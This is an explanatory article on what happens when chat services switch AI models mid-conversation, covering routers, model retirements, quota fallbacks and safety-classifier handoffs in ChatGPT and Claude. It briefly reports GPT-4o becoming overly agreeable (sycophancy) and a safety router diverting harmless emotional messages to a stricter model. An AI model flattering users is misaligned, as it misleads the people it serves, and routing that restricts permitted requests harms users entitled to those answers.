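# When the AI model changes in the middle of a conversation: consistency, disclosure and responsibility for earlier answers

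## What carries over when a different model answers the next message?

A chat service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude shows its users a conversation with one assistant. The assistant's words come from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The service can switch to another model partway through a conversation, which then continues in the same window. The provider may have retired the old model overnight, a safety check may have sent one message to a different model, or the user may have used up a weekly allowance.

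A turn is a single message from the user or the assistant. A handoff is the point where a different model starts writing the assistant's turns. The earlier model wrote the answers before the handoff, and the later model writes the ones after it.

In turn 1 of an invented four-turn conversation, a user planning a trip to Lisbon asks for a hotel and wants to know whether she can cancel. In turn 2 the assistant recommends one and says the hotel will refund the full price if she cancels at least 48 hours before check-in. She books it. In turn 3 she writes that her plans may change and asks whether she would get all her money back if she cancelled three days before arrival. The service has changed models since turn 2, so a different model receives turn 3 and writes turn 4. Its answer depends on the refund rule, which the earlier model stated.

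### How the conversation reaches a model

A language model keeps no memory between turns. Answering a message doesn't change its weights (the billions of numbers set by training), so anything it needs to take into account has to be in the input for that answer. OpenAI describes each text request to its API (the interface through which other software calls a model) as "independent and stateless". Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, tells developers that by default they must send the full conversation history with every request. To get turn 4, the software sends turns 1, 2 and 3 together, and the model processes all of them, whether or not it wrote turn 2.

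Both companies also offer to store the conversation. OpenAI keeps messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting identifier, and Anthropic has a beta feature that holds a thread for five minutes after its last request. This saves the developer some work, but the model still has to process the earlier turns. When a developer links a new request to a previous response, OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) as input.

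Every message in the conversation history has the role "user", "assistant" or, for instructions from the developer, "system". Anthropic's API returns the model's name with each answer, but the name is outside the content that the developer copies into the next request, where the answer is labelled only "assistant". Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them by hand. The later model therefore receives the refund rule under the same label as it would receive its own earlier answer or a sentence that a programmer typed.

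### What the later model gets, and what it may miss

The visible text of the conversation normally carries over in full. The system prompt, the instructions that a service puts ahead of the conversation, can also carry over, although a provider can write a different one for each model. The new model can also receive saved memories, which are notes about a user that a service keeps from one conversation to the next. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in *What to expect when models change* that prior conversations can carry over to newer models, along with any interests, preferences or goals they have shared. Material from tools can carry over as well. Anthropic lists memory, web search results, files and content from connected apps in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* among the things a model reads besides the latest message.

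In the Lisbon case, if the earlier model used a tool to fetch the hotel's terms and the service kept them in the history, the later model can check the 48-hour rule against them. If the earlier model produced the rule from its training, the history contains only the rule, with no source to check it against.

Even the text of a conversation may not carry over in full. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per request, so a history that fits one model may be too long for another, and the service then has to shorten it. Instructions that a developer adds partway through a conversation as a system message can also be lost. Some Claude models do not accept these messages, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers to leave them out of requests to such models. If the travel company had added a system message after turn 2 noting that the hotel had changed its refund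 terms that morning, a model of this type taking over at turn 3 would answer without that information unless the developer supplied it another way.

Hidden reasoning is the text that a model writes for itself before it answers, and users see only a summary of it or nothing at all. This reasoning often doesn't reach the next model. Anthropic explains that a Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models, and that the API drops the rest without returning an error. The earlier model might have reasoned that 48 hours is usual for hotels of this sort but that it had not checked this one. If its answer in turn 2 left out that doubt, the later model sees only a confidently stated rule.

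Under standard caching, the earlier model's cached computation does not carry over. As a model processes text, it computes internal values for every token, known as keys and values. Services keep these in a KV cache so that they need not process the whole history again at each turn. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) points out that two models with different weights produce different values for the same words, even when they share an architecture, so the standard method cannot reuse another model's cache. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* states the rule for its own service: "Prompt caches are per-model." The later model has to process the conversation afresh, at some extra cost, but none of the text is lost.

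That rule is a matter of engineering, and researchers have tried breaking it. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) gave updated models the caches of predecessors with the same architecture and size. The models had to find one value in a long list of records. At about 32,000 tokens, GLM-5.3 scored 90.6% with the old model's cache and 86.5% with its own, a gap of eight questions out of 192, so the old cache at least did not lower its score. An updated Qwen3 model scored 55.2% with its own cache and 13.0% with its predecessor's.

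Tao and colleagues got their oddest result from a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It mostly repeated the question and scored zero with its own cache, but it scored 91% at 2,000 tokens with the fully trained version's cache, even though its own weights were unchanged. They conclude that a cache carries the first model's processing of the instructions as well as of the facts. If providers started reusing caches this way to save time, a later model would use part of the earlier model's processing of the conversation, and the transcript would not show it.

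### Weights, serving setup and product name

"The model" can mean the weights, the name in a menu or a line of code, or the whole service that produces the answers. The service includes the serving setup, which covers the system prompt, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), the numerical precision of the calculations, the settings for picking each next word, and any safety checks in front of the model. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

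A model's name can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date, that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that its behavior stays consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version at any time. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, so a developer who sent the same request to chat-latest on October 6 and October 8 reached two different versions. Google Cloud has similar aliases for its Gemini models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that an older OpenAI alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, was risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

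A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's older scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, even though its name has no date either.

A model's behavior can also change under the same snapshot name. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, which occasionally makes a minor difference to its behavior. Larger changes are possible too. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. It kept both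 names and did not specify whether the fix changed the weights, but either way the fix would have affected an app that sends in photographs of hotel vouchers.

The weights can also stay fixed while the name changes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. If a Fable user's question triggered the cybersecurity check, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, while a Mythos user with the cyber safeguards lifted got the answer from Mythos. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, sells chat-latest under a different name but forwards every request to OpenAI, so only the label differs.

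One label can also cover several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers the "GPT-6" settings from Instant to Extra High in ChatGPT's menu, while GPT-6 Astra powers Pro. A user who moves from Extra High to Pro during a conversation causes a handoff, perhaps without realizing it.

### The ways a model changes under a user

Most handoffs are not the user's choice. The table sorts them by who makes the decision.

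| Kind of change | What happens | Who decides | Possible between two turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The provider withdraws a model | The provider; on an API, the developer then picks the replacement | Yes, if the retirement date falls between them |
| Router | A component chooses a model for each message | Whoever runs the router: the provider, the developer or an intermediary | Yes, at any message |
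| Safety fallback | A safety check stops the first model and another one answers | The provider sets the check; users or developers may control the switch | Yes, and sometimes in the middle of an answer |
| Quota or outage fallback | The first model is over its limit or unavailable and another one answers | The provider for quotas; often the developer or an intermediary for outages | Yes |
| Silent update | The provider alters the weights or serving setup without telling users at the time | The provider | Yes |
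| Substitution by a reseller | A reseller serves a different model from the one it names | The reseller | Yes |

The last column is so uniform because each answer comes from a separate, stateless request, and whoever handles that request can send it to a different model.

Who chooses the replacement model can depend on where the person is using the old one. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 but kept it in the API. ChatGPT conversations that began on a retired model default to a newer one. In Anthropic's API, according to the company, all requests to a retired Claude model fail until the developer changes the model name in the code. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives developers advance notice of shutdown dates and recommends replacements. For one group of image models, the notice period was six months.

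Fallbacks divide in a similar way. Under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT automatically moves subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium setting when they reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro. In the Claude apps, a safety fallback is on by default and users can switch it off, but API developers have to switch it on. The API's built-in fallback does not cover outages. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an overload error goes back to the developer, whose own software must handle any switch to another model.

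Substitution means that a customer pays for one model and gets another. OpenRouter's renamed alias is not substitution, because the company openly states which model the name refers to.

### Continuity of style, competence and commitments

People who complain that the assistant has changed can mean different things. One is a change in style, such as its tone, its warmth, the length of its answers or its habit of answering in lists. OpenAI warns users that tone or style may change with a new model. When it retired GPT-4o, which some users had become attached to, it acknowledged that the loss would frustrate them.

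Competence is what the assistant can do and how reliably it does it. The subscriber who drops from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking gets an older model and a lower thinking level, and may not notice until they ask a hard question. Switching to an equally capable or stronger model can also affect performance. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports measurable changes in performance even when a different model wrote only the final turn.

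Commitments are the facts the assistant has asserted, the promises it has made and the actions it has taken. The refund rule is an asserted fact, and whether it is true depends on the hotel, not on which model stated it. If the assistant had also offered in turn 2 to remind the user before the deadline, that would be a promise. Unless the earlier model had put the reminder in a calendar or another tool, the promise would exist only as a sentence in the conversation history. If the assistant had booked the room itself, the booking would remain in place regardless of how the later model interpreted it.

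A handoff can preserve one of these and break another. In turn 4, the new model might match the friendly tone of turn 2 but tell the user that the hotel never gives refunds. Or a more capable model might confirm the 48-hour rule without checking it, in a much drier voice. The user has already paid for the room because of the answer in turn 2, so the commitment matters more to her than the voice.

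## Why do chat services change the model in a running conversation?

Strong models cost more to run than small ones and usually take longer to answer. Sending every message to the strongest model would spend a lot of money on questions a small model could handle, while using only the small model would lead to more wrong answers on hard questions. A router instead picks a model for each message, so one conversation can switch back and forth between models. Conversations also switch models when a provider retires a model or a subscriber uses up an allowance, and computing cost is part of the reason for both.

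### How a router decides

The router has to choose before any model has answered, so it works from predictions. It reads the message and estimates each model's chance of answering well. With two models, a reasonable rule is to use the strong one when

V × (p − q) > extra cost + price of the extra delay

p is the strong model's chance of a good answer, q is the cheap model's, and V is what a good answer is worth to the service. The service has to put a price on the user's waiting time to add it to the cost.

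Suppose that in the Lisbon conversation a good answer is worth 10 cents, the strong model costs 1 cent more than the cheap one, and the service counts the longer wait as another cent. The strong model is then worth using only if it raises the chance of a good answer by more than 20 percentage points. In turn 1 the user asks for a hotel, and the router estimates a 65% chance of a good answer from the cheap model and 95% from the strong one. The expected gain is 3 cents, so the strong model writes turn 2. In turn 3 she asks whether she would get all her money back, which looks like a routine question. The estimates are now 85% and 97%, the expected gain is only 1.2 cents, and the cheap model writes turn 4. If she then asks for a five-day itinerary with train times, the estimates might be 50% and 90%, and the strong model would write turn 6. The model would then have changed twice in three answers,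 although each choice was reasonable on its own.

*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for any number of models. Its router picks the model with the highest value of (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only quality counts, to 1, where only cost counts. For two models, this is the comparison above without the delay, with (1 − λ)/λ in place of V.

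A router can also pick the cheapest model that meets a set minimum chance of success. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built such a router for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. If no model reaches the minimum, the router normally picks the one most likely to succeed. If it predicts that every model will fail, it sends the question back to the agent, which can ask the user to clarify or try the most expensive model anyway.

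None of these rules has a separate term for whether the new answer will be consistent with what an earlier model told the user. Consistency counts only to the extent that predicted quality reflects it.

### Why rules for single questions work badly in a chat

The model that answers receives the conversation history, but the router may choose that model based only on the latest message. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who has been discussing COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" The question is easy on its own, but here it is about diet during an illness, and a small model may be a poor choice for it.

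If the router reads the whole history, a long block of code from earlier in the chat can dominate its estimate after the user has moved on to something unrelated. Searching the history for similar turns can miss relevant ones, because a question about food may share few words with an earlier discussion of symptoms. Xue and colleagues' router keeps one summary of the last few turns and another of the whole conversation. A learned setting between 0 and 1 controls how much this history affects the prediction for the current message.

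The service also has to decide how much of the conversation to put in the model's prompt. *SWRouter* (2026) points out that this makes routers hard to evaluate. A bad answer may mean that the router chose the wrong model or that the service left out a turn that any model would have needed.

Cost estimates are also wrong if they ignore the current model's cache. Xue and colleagues cite a price for Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for tokens already in the cache. If the input is 20,000 tokens long and 19,500 of them are cached, Sonnet's input cost is about 0.7 cents. With another model that has a list price of $1.00 per million and nothing cached, the same input would cost 2 cents. A router that compared only list prices would switch to the other model, and the service would pay more than twice as much for the input.

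Even without a cache, a model with lower list prices can cost more to use, because some models produce far more tokens than others. Agarwal and colleagues compared Qwen-3.5-9B with GPT-5-nano in the first version of their paper, from May 2026. The two models had the same input price, and Qwen's output price was less than half of GPT-5-nano's. Qwen still cost slightly more per question, and it produced more tokens than any other model in the test.

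### How well routing works

The current version of Switchcraft chooses among eight models. It makes the choice with a small language model of 67 million weights, almost always in under 17 milliseconds. This small model can process only 512 tokens at a time. The latest user message goes in first, then a short list of the available tools, then earlier turns, newest first, until the space runs out. In a long chat, the beginning therefore doesn't fit in the router's input.

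Agarwal and colleagues tested the router Switchcraft on 9,746 questions that called for an action such as placing a stock order. They counted an answer as correct only if it called the right tool with the right details, since confusing "Buy" with "Sell" makes the agent do the opposite of what the user wanted. Switchcraft got 78.3% right, against 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and cost 59% less, at about 0.28 cents per question instead of 0.66. A router can beat every model it chooses from because the models fail on different questions. Some models succeeded and others failed on 58.8% of the questions, and all eight failed on 14.3%.

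Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether a router should still choose a model at every turn when savings from caching are counted. Compared with choosing at every turn, favoring the model already in the conversation cost 7.3% more for about the same accuracy, and keeping the model chosen at the first turn was 5.7 percentage points less accurate. On these tasks, the benefit of choosing again outweighed the lost savings from caching.

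*MTRouter* (2026) compared its own router with an earlier one, Router-R1, on longer agent tasks and found that frequent switching did not make a router more successful. It also notes that frequent switches reduce the use of cached text and raise the cost of long histories. This is compatible with reconsidering the choice of model at every turn, since a router can do that and still usually choose the same model.

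For ordinary chat, the best evidence comes from Xue and colleagues, who used real conversations from two public collections and rated the answers of five models at each turn. Their router matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best competing router. This test and the main Switchcraft test both score each turn separately, so a router could do well on them and still switch the Lisbon user to a model that contradicts the refund rule, as long as the scorer rated the new answer highly. The newer Switchcraft paper also includes some tasks that run to completion in simulated environments, where the router beat every model used alone except GPT-5.4, which cost 3.8 times as much.

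### The rise and removal of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *ChatGPT release notes* describe the new default as "a single auto-switching system". ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Paying users could select the reasoning model themselves.

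Five days later OpenAI gave users a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paid users. It still expected most people to want Auto. The router got many more people to use reasoning models, with the share of free users who did so rising from under 1% to 7%, according to WIRED. Reasoning takes more time and computing power than a quick answer, so an increase of that size in a free product is expensive.

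On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for the Free plan and for Go, its cheapest paid plan. Free users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice", but free users could already select Thinking by hand, so it only removed an option. The change presumably also saved computing power, a reason OpenAI did not mention.

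Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router for another nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, explains how it worked by then. When a user chose Instant, ChatGPT could switch to Thinking if the task seemed complex, though the user could turn this switching off. If the reasoning was short, ChatGPT didn't always display any sign of it, so users couldn't see some of the switches. Plus subscribers who chose Thinking themselves got a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of 32,000, but the larger window did not apply when the router made the switch.

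On September 14, 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users worldwide from Instant to Thinking but kept automatic switches for safety purposes, according to its release notes for that day. By then, the difficulty router no longer changed the underlying model for these subscribers. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced both their instant and their reasoned answers since August 6, so an automatic switch changed only how long the model spent reasoning.

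As of early December 2026, Plus and Pro users set the thinking level themselves. Free and Go users can press a Think button for harder questions. ChatGPT Business still has a "Higher intelligence" setting, which controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking on its own while Instant is selected. OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which model the free plan uses. The release notes for October 7 list GPT-6 Luna, but the December help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

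Even without a router, a conversation can move to a new model if the user has chosen "Latest" in the newer menu. OpenAI sets "Latest" to GPT-6.2 for every available level from Instant to Extra High. Someone who selected GPT-5.6 Sol stays on that model. A user who wants the same model next month therefore has to select it by version number, and can keep it only until OpenAI retires it.

### What happens to old chats when a model retires

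A provider has to keep computing capacity available for every model it offers, including those that few people choose. In August 2025 OpenAI limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run the models. OpenAI announced that model's retirement in May 2026, explaining in its *Model Release Notes* that it was withdrawing older models with limited usage to better serve the newer ones.

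When ChatGPT moves old chats off a retired model, the successor depends on which model they used.

| Model retired from ChatGPT | Date | Model that continues existing chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | March 11, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | March 11, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.1 Pro | March 11, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, Thinking and Pro | June 12, 2026 | The corresponding GPT-5.5 model |
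| GPT-4.5 | June 26, 2026 | GPT-5.5 |

If the Lisbon user had asked GPT-5.1 Thinking about hotels on March 10 and returned on March 12 to ask about her refund, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have answered. OpenAI said on its June help page that older chats now ran on GPT-5.5 equivalents and warned that outputs "may differ when you continue them." It didn't specify what may differ, so a user can't tell whether to expect a new tone or a different answer about her refund.

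An old conversation can be moved to a new model more than once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that users' chats now default to the equivalent GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model. But OpenAI only introduced those models to ChatGPT in the first week of March, so anyone who continued a GPT-4o chat in late February must have used a different model in between. Custom GPTs, the assistants that users set up with their own instructions, also moved to the closest equivalent model, although business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until April 3.

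### When the quota runs out

A subscription usually includes a limited number of answers from the expensive models. When a user reaches the limit, the service can refuse to answer, make the user wait, or continue with a smaller model. ChatGPT has often continued with a smaller model. In June 2026, Plus and Go users could send up to 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which their chats switched to a "mini" version until the limit reset. A long conversation could move to the smaller model and back again. The switch happens regardless of how difficult the next question is, so the smaller model may get the user's hardest question.

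Users cannot select some of these substitutes. On July 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the fallback for people who had reached their limits. OpenAI left the new model out of the menu because it was only a fallback. GPT-5.4 mini had the same role for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking from March 2026. Users who preferred the substitute, or wanted to test it before relying on it, could not choose it directly.

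A service can also ask the user before switching. When OpenAI introduced a smaller coding model in November 2025, its coding tool Codex offered to switch users to it once they had used 90% of a five-hour allowance. Programmers could then save the rest of the stronger model's allowance for a harder part of the job. ChatGPT's fallback is automatic, so its users can't do this.

OpenAI has since loosened its limits. It gave Free and Go users unlimited text chats in August 2026, subject to safeguards against abuse. In September it stopped moving Plus and Pro users to a smaller voice model when they reached a voice limit. Thinking still has limits, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" when a user reaches one.

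### Giving every effort level the same tone

In August 2026 OpenAI tried to make changes of thinking level less noticeable. Until then, Plus and Pro users who moved from Instant to Thinking could get a different style as well as a more careful answer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would now power both, with a slider to set the amount of thinking. OpenAI explained that moving the slider up should feel like the model taking extra time, not like switching to another model with its own style.

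Using a single model is a more direct fix than training two models to sound alike, since the same weights produce every answer. But the announcement doesn't include any measurement of whether the tone became more consistent. Its figures are about accuracy. In an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The change also applies only to ordinary chats, because Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming, use a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

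A uniform tone makes a handoff harder to notice, because a change of style is one of the few signs a user can spot without help. If the two models sounded exactly alike, the Lisbon user would have less reason to check whether turn 4 still agreed with turn 2.

### People who lose a familiar model

Some users care a great deal about a model's style. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within five days. On August 15 it also made GPT-5 warmer, because people had found it too reserved and professional.

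In *"Please, don't kill the only model that feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest over the loss of GPT-4o, both by theme and statistically. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and objected to losing a tool, while others described it as a companion. Lai found that taking away the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. If that is correct, a provider could reduce the anger by keeping the old model selectable for a while, even if the new one were no warmer.

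The study cannot show how many ChatGPT users felt this way. People who posted under a protest hashtag already objected to the change, and those who didn't notice it or preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post. Public posts also don't show whether the distress lasted, or whether the writers were lonely before they started using the model.

In early 2023, the company behind Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed erotic role-play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) through users' online posts and a series of experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and to value the new version less. In a further study, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

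Unlike most people who use ChatGPT, Replika's users had chosen an app designed for companionship, and the company had removed something specific that many of them wanted. A person who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may feel nothing when the model changes. Still, the Replika case makes it less likely that the reaction to GPT-4o was limited to one model or one hashtag. In both cases people could keep using the same app and still had their conversation history, but some felt that the one they had been talking to was gone.

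OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had valued, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Low use is a fair reason to stop devoting computing power to a model, but the percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could easily be several hundred thousand people. Free users could not select GPT-4o after August 2025, so if the total includes them, the share among people who had the choice was higher.

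OpenAI also had a reason not to copy GPT-4o's manner too closely. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to the model because its answers had become overly agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer that August, it said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy, and called warmth without flattery "an ongoing research challenge". Some of what users missed may have been the behavior OpenAI was trying to remove. The two studies can't settle that, because they measured attachment and loss, not whether the older model's answers were good for people.

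Neither OpenAI's usage figure nor the research resolves the objections of users attached to an older model. A provider can have good reasons to retire a model that a small group will grieve for, and the grief can be real even if the replacement is better on every test. The complaints have also continued with later models. On November 24, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. One called the change "painful". In early December, GPT-5.6 Sol was still in ChatGPT's menu, and OpenAI said on its help page that the GPT-6 rollout itself would not retire any older selectable model.

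## What happens when a safety check hands the conversation to another model?

In late September 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, some of them found that another model was writing some of the replies in their conversations. OpenAI had started testing a second router in ChatGPT. The first router chose a model based on how difficult a message was, partly to save money. The new one sent messages on sensitive and emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

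Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The router processed each message separately and the switch was temporary, so a conversation could go from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back within three answers. ChatGPT didn't announce the switch, but it would name the active model if asked.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI had announced the plan on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. The company argued that a person in acute distress would therefore get a more helpful answer from a model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model they had picked.

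The test covered much more than acute distress. The Decoder described one user's technical review, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labeled gpt-5-chat-safety, as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. Other users got similar results. Critics found the switching patronizing and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. These reports show that the router moved some harmless messages, but they can't show how often.

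Naming the model on request only helps users who already suspect a switch. Someone who had been telling GPT-4o about a death in the family and then got a cooler reply might not think to ask which model wrote it.

OpenAI had grounds to worry about its default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 Instant avoided disallowed content in only 27.3% of test cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania, compared with 92.6% for the version released on October 3. In cases involving unhealthy emotional reliance, the rate rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so ordinary conversations would have gone much better. The addendum doesn't give scores for GPT-4o or for the models that took over from it, so it can't show how much the router helped. The results do suggest that by October there was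 less reason to move people away from the default model.

OpenAI still switches models automatically for safety reasons in ChatGPT, but it handles some flagged requests differently. When a cybersecurity or biology request to GPT-5.6 in its coding tool Codex needs an extra check, the user sees a notice that the answer may take longer. The user may also get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models as part of this check. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer who uses the company's specialist cybersecurity models on the API gets an error if their traffic looks suspicious, and may temporarily lose access to the model.

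### How a fallback works in the Claude apps

Anthropic tells users about each switch, but the switch lasts longer than the notice. The process starts with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, not only the latest message, so a harmless question can trigger a switch because of text the user didn't write. If the assistant had looked up the Lisbon hotel and found a technical report on how thieves broke into its booking system, the cybersecurity classifier might react to the report even though the user had only asked about a refund.

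When a classifier flags a request, it stops the first model from answering. The app then runs the same request on a less capable model in the same conversation. The app shows the user a notice about the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

The model picker then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, which they can do at any time. But the flagged material is still in the history and may set off the same check again, so one flagged search result in turn 3 could determine which model writes every later answer. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses when a classifier blocks a request, and they can then send the message to a less capable model themselves.

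Which model takes over depends on the subject and on the first model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for the two Opus models in the table.

| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
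| Some work on building frontier AI models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract hidden reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked, with no fallback | Blocked, with no fallback |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same replacements for cybersecurity and biology. For attempts to extract hidden reasoning, the API has no recommended fallback from any model.

Anthropic matches the safeguards to what each model can do. Opus 5 can take over biology questions because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that most concern the company. Opus 5 has its own checks for cybersecurity requests, so those go to the older Opus 4.8. A conversation can therefore move down twice, from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 after a biology question, and then from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 after a question about software exploits.

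### When the API blocks an answer halfway through

On the API, if the developer hasn't switched fallback on, a blocked request returns a technically successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason, usually along with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates will never detect these refusals.

A developer can let the API retry the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three models to try in order. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no built-in fallback, so developers who use it have to arrange the retry in their own software. If the replacement model is overloaded or over its limit, the refusal stands.

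The setting applies to one request at a time, so an app that includes it in ordinary messages but omits it from its "try again" button will still get refusals there. Anthropic's Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) also explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when several AI agents work on one job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model, and the others stay on Fable.

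A classifier can also stop a model partway through an answer. What happens next depends on whether the app was streaming, which means showing the words as the model produces them. Suppose the classifier stops Fable after 300 words. In a streaming request, the user has already seen those words, so the API keeps them and the second model continues from the last one. The answer then contains text from two models. In a non-streaming request, the user hasn't seen the 300 words, so the API leaves them out and the second model writes a whole answer without receiving them. Anthropic charges for the 300 words in both cases.

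A technical setting that the user doesn't see determines whether the second model continues the first model's unfinished answer, which it might have begun differently, or starts again. If it continues, the API gives it only the text of that answer. Tool calls and other material stay in the response, but the second model doesn't receive them as context.

Late refusals can be common in specialist work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on several of its biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback to avoid losing progress.

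### Sticky routing and the missing marker

When a refusal leads to a handoff, the API puts a marker in the answer at the point where the second model takes over. The marker includes both models' names and the reason for the switch. In June 2026, according to Bricken and colleagues, a streaming answer had no marker if the classifier blocked the first model before that model had written anything. The API now puts the marker at the start of such answers.

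Later turns usually have no marker, because of sticky routing. After a fallback, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model, if they include the fallback setting. This saves paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. The record lasts about an hour and contains the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves.

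No model has declined these later turns, so the API has no refusal to mark. In the Lisbon conversation, turn 4 would carry the marker, and turns 6 and 8 would look like ordinary answers. A developer can still find out which model wrote them, because each response includes the name of the model that answered, and its usage record has an entry for the fallback model but none for the requested model. An app that checked only for the marker would tell the user that the fallback model wrote turn 4, but not that it also wrote turns 6 and 8.

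Sticky routing is also "best-effort", so the API can try the first model again at any time. If the Lisbon user came back after two hours, her next message would probably go to Fable first. If the classifier let it through, Fable would write the answer. This second handoff would have no marker either, since nothing had been refused.

Professional testers have also had trouble telling which model produced an answer. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate Fable's work from Opus's.

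### What the second model cannot read

Anthropic says that after a refusal, none of the permitted fallback models can read the blocked model's hidden reasoning. Opus 4.8 can read only the reasoning of its own generation and earlier models. Opus 5 can read all of that plus its own. Fable 5 can read the reasoning of both Opus models, but they can't read Fable 5's.

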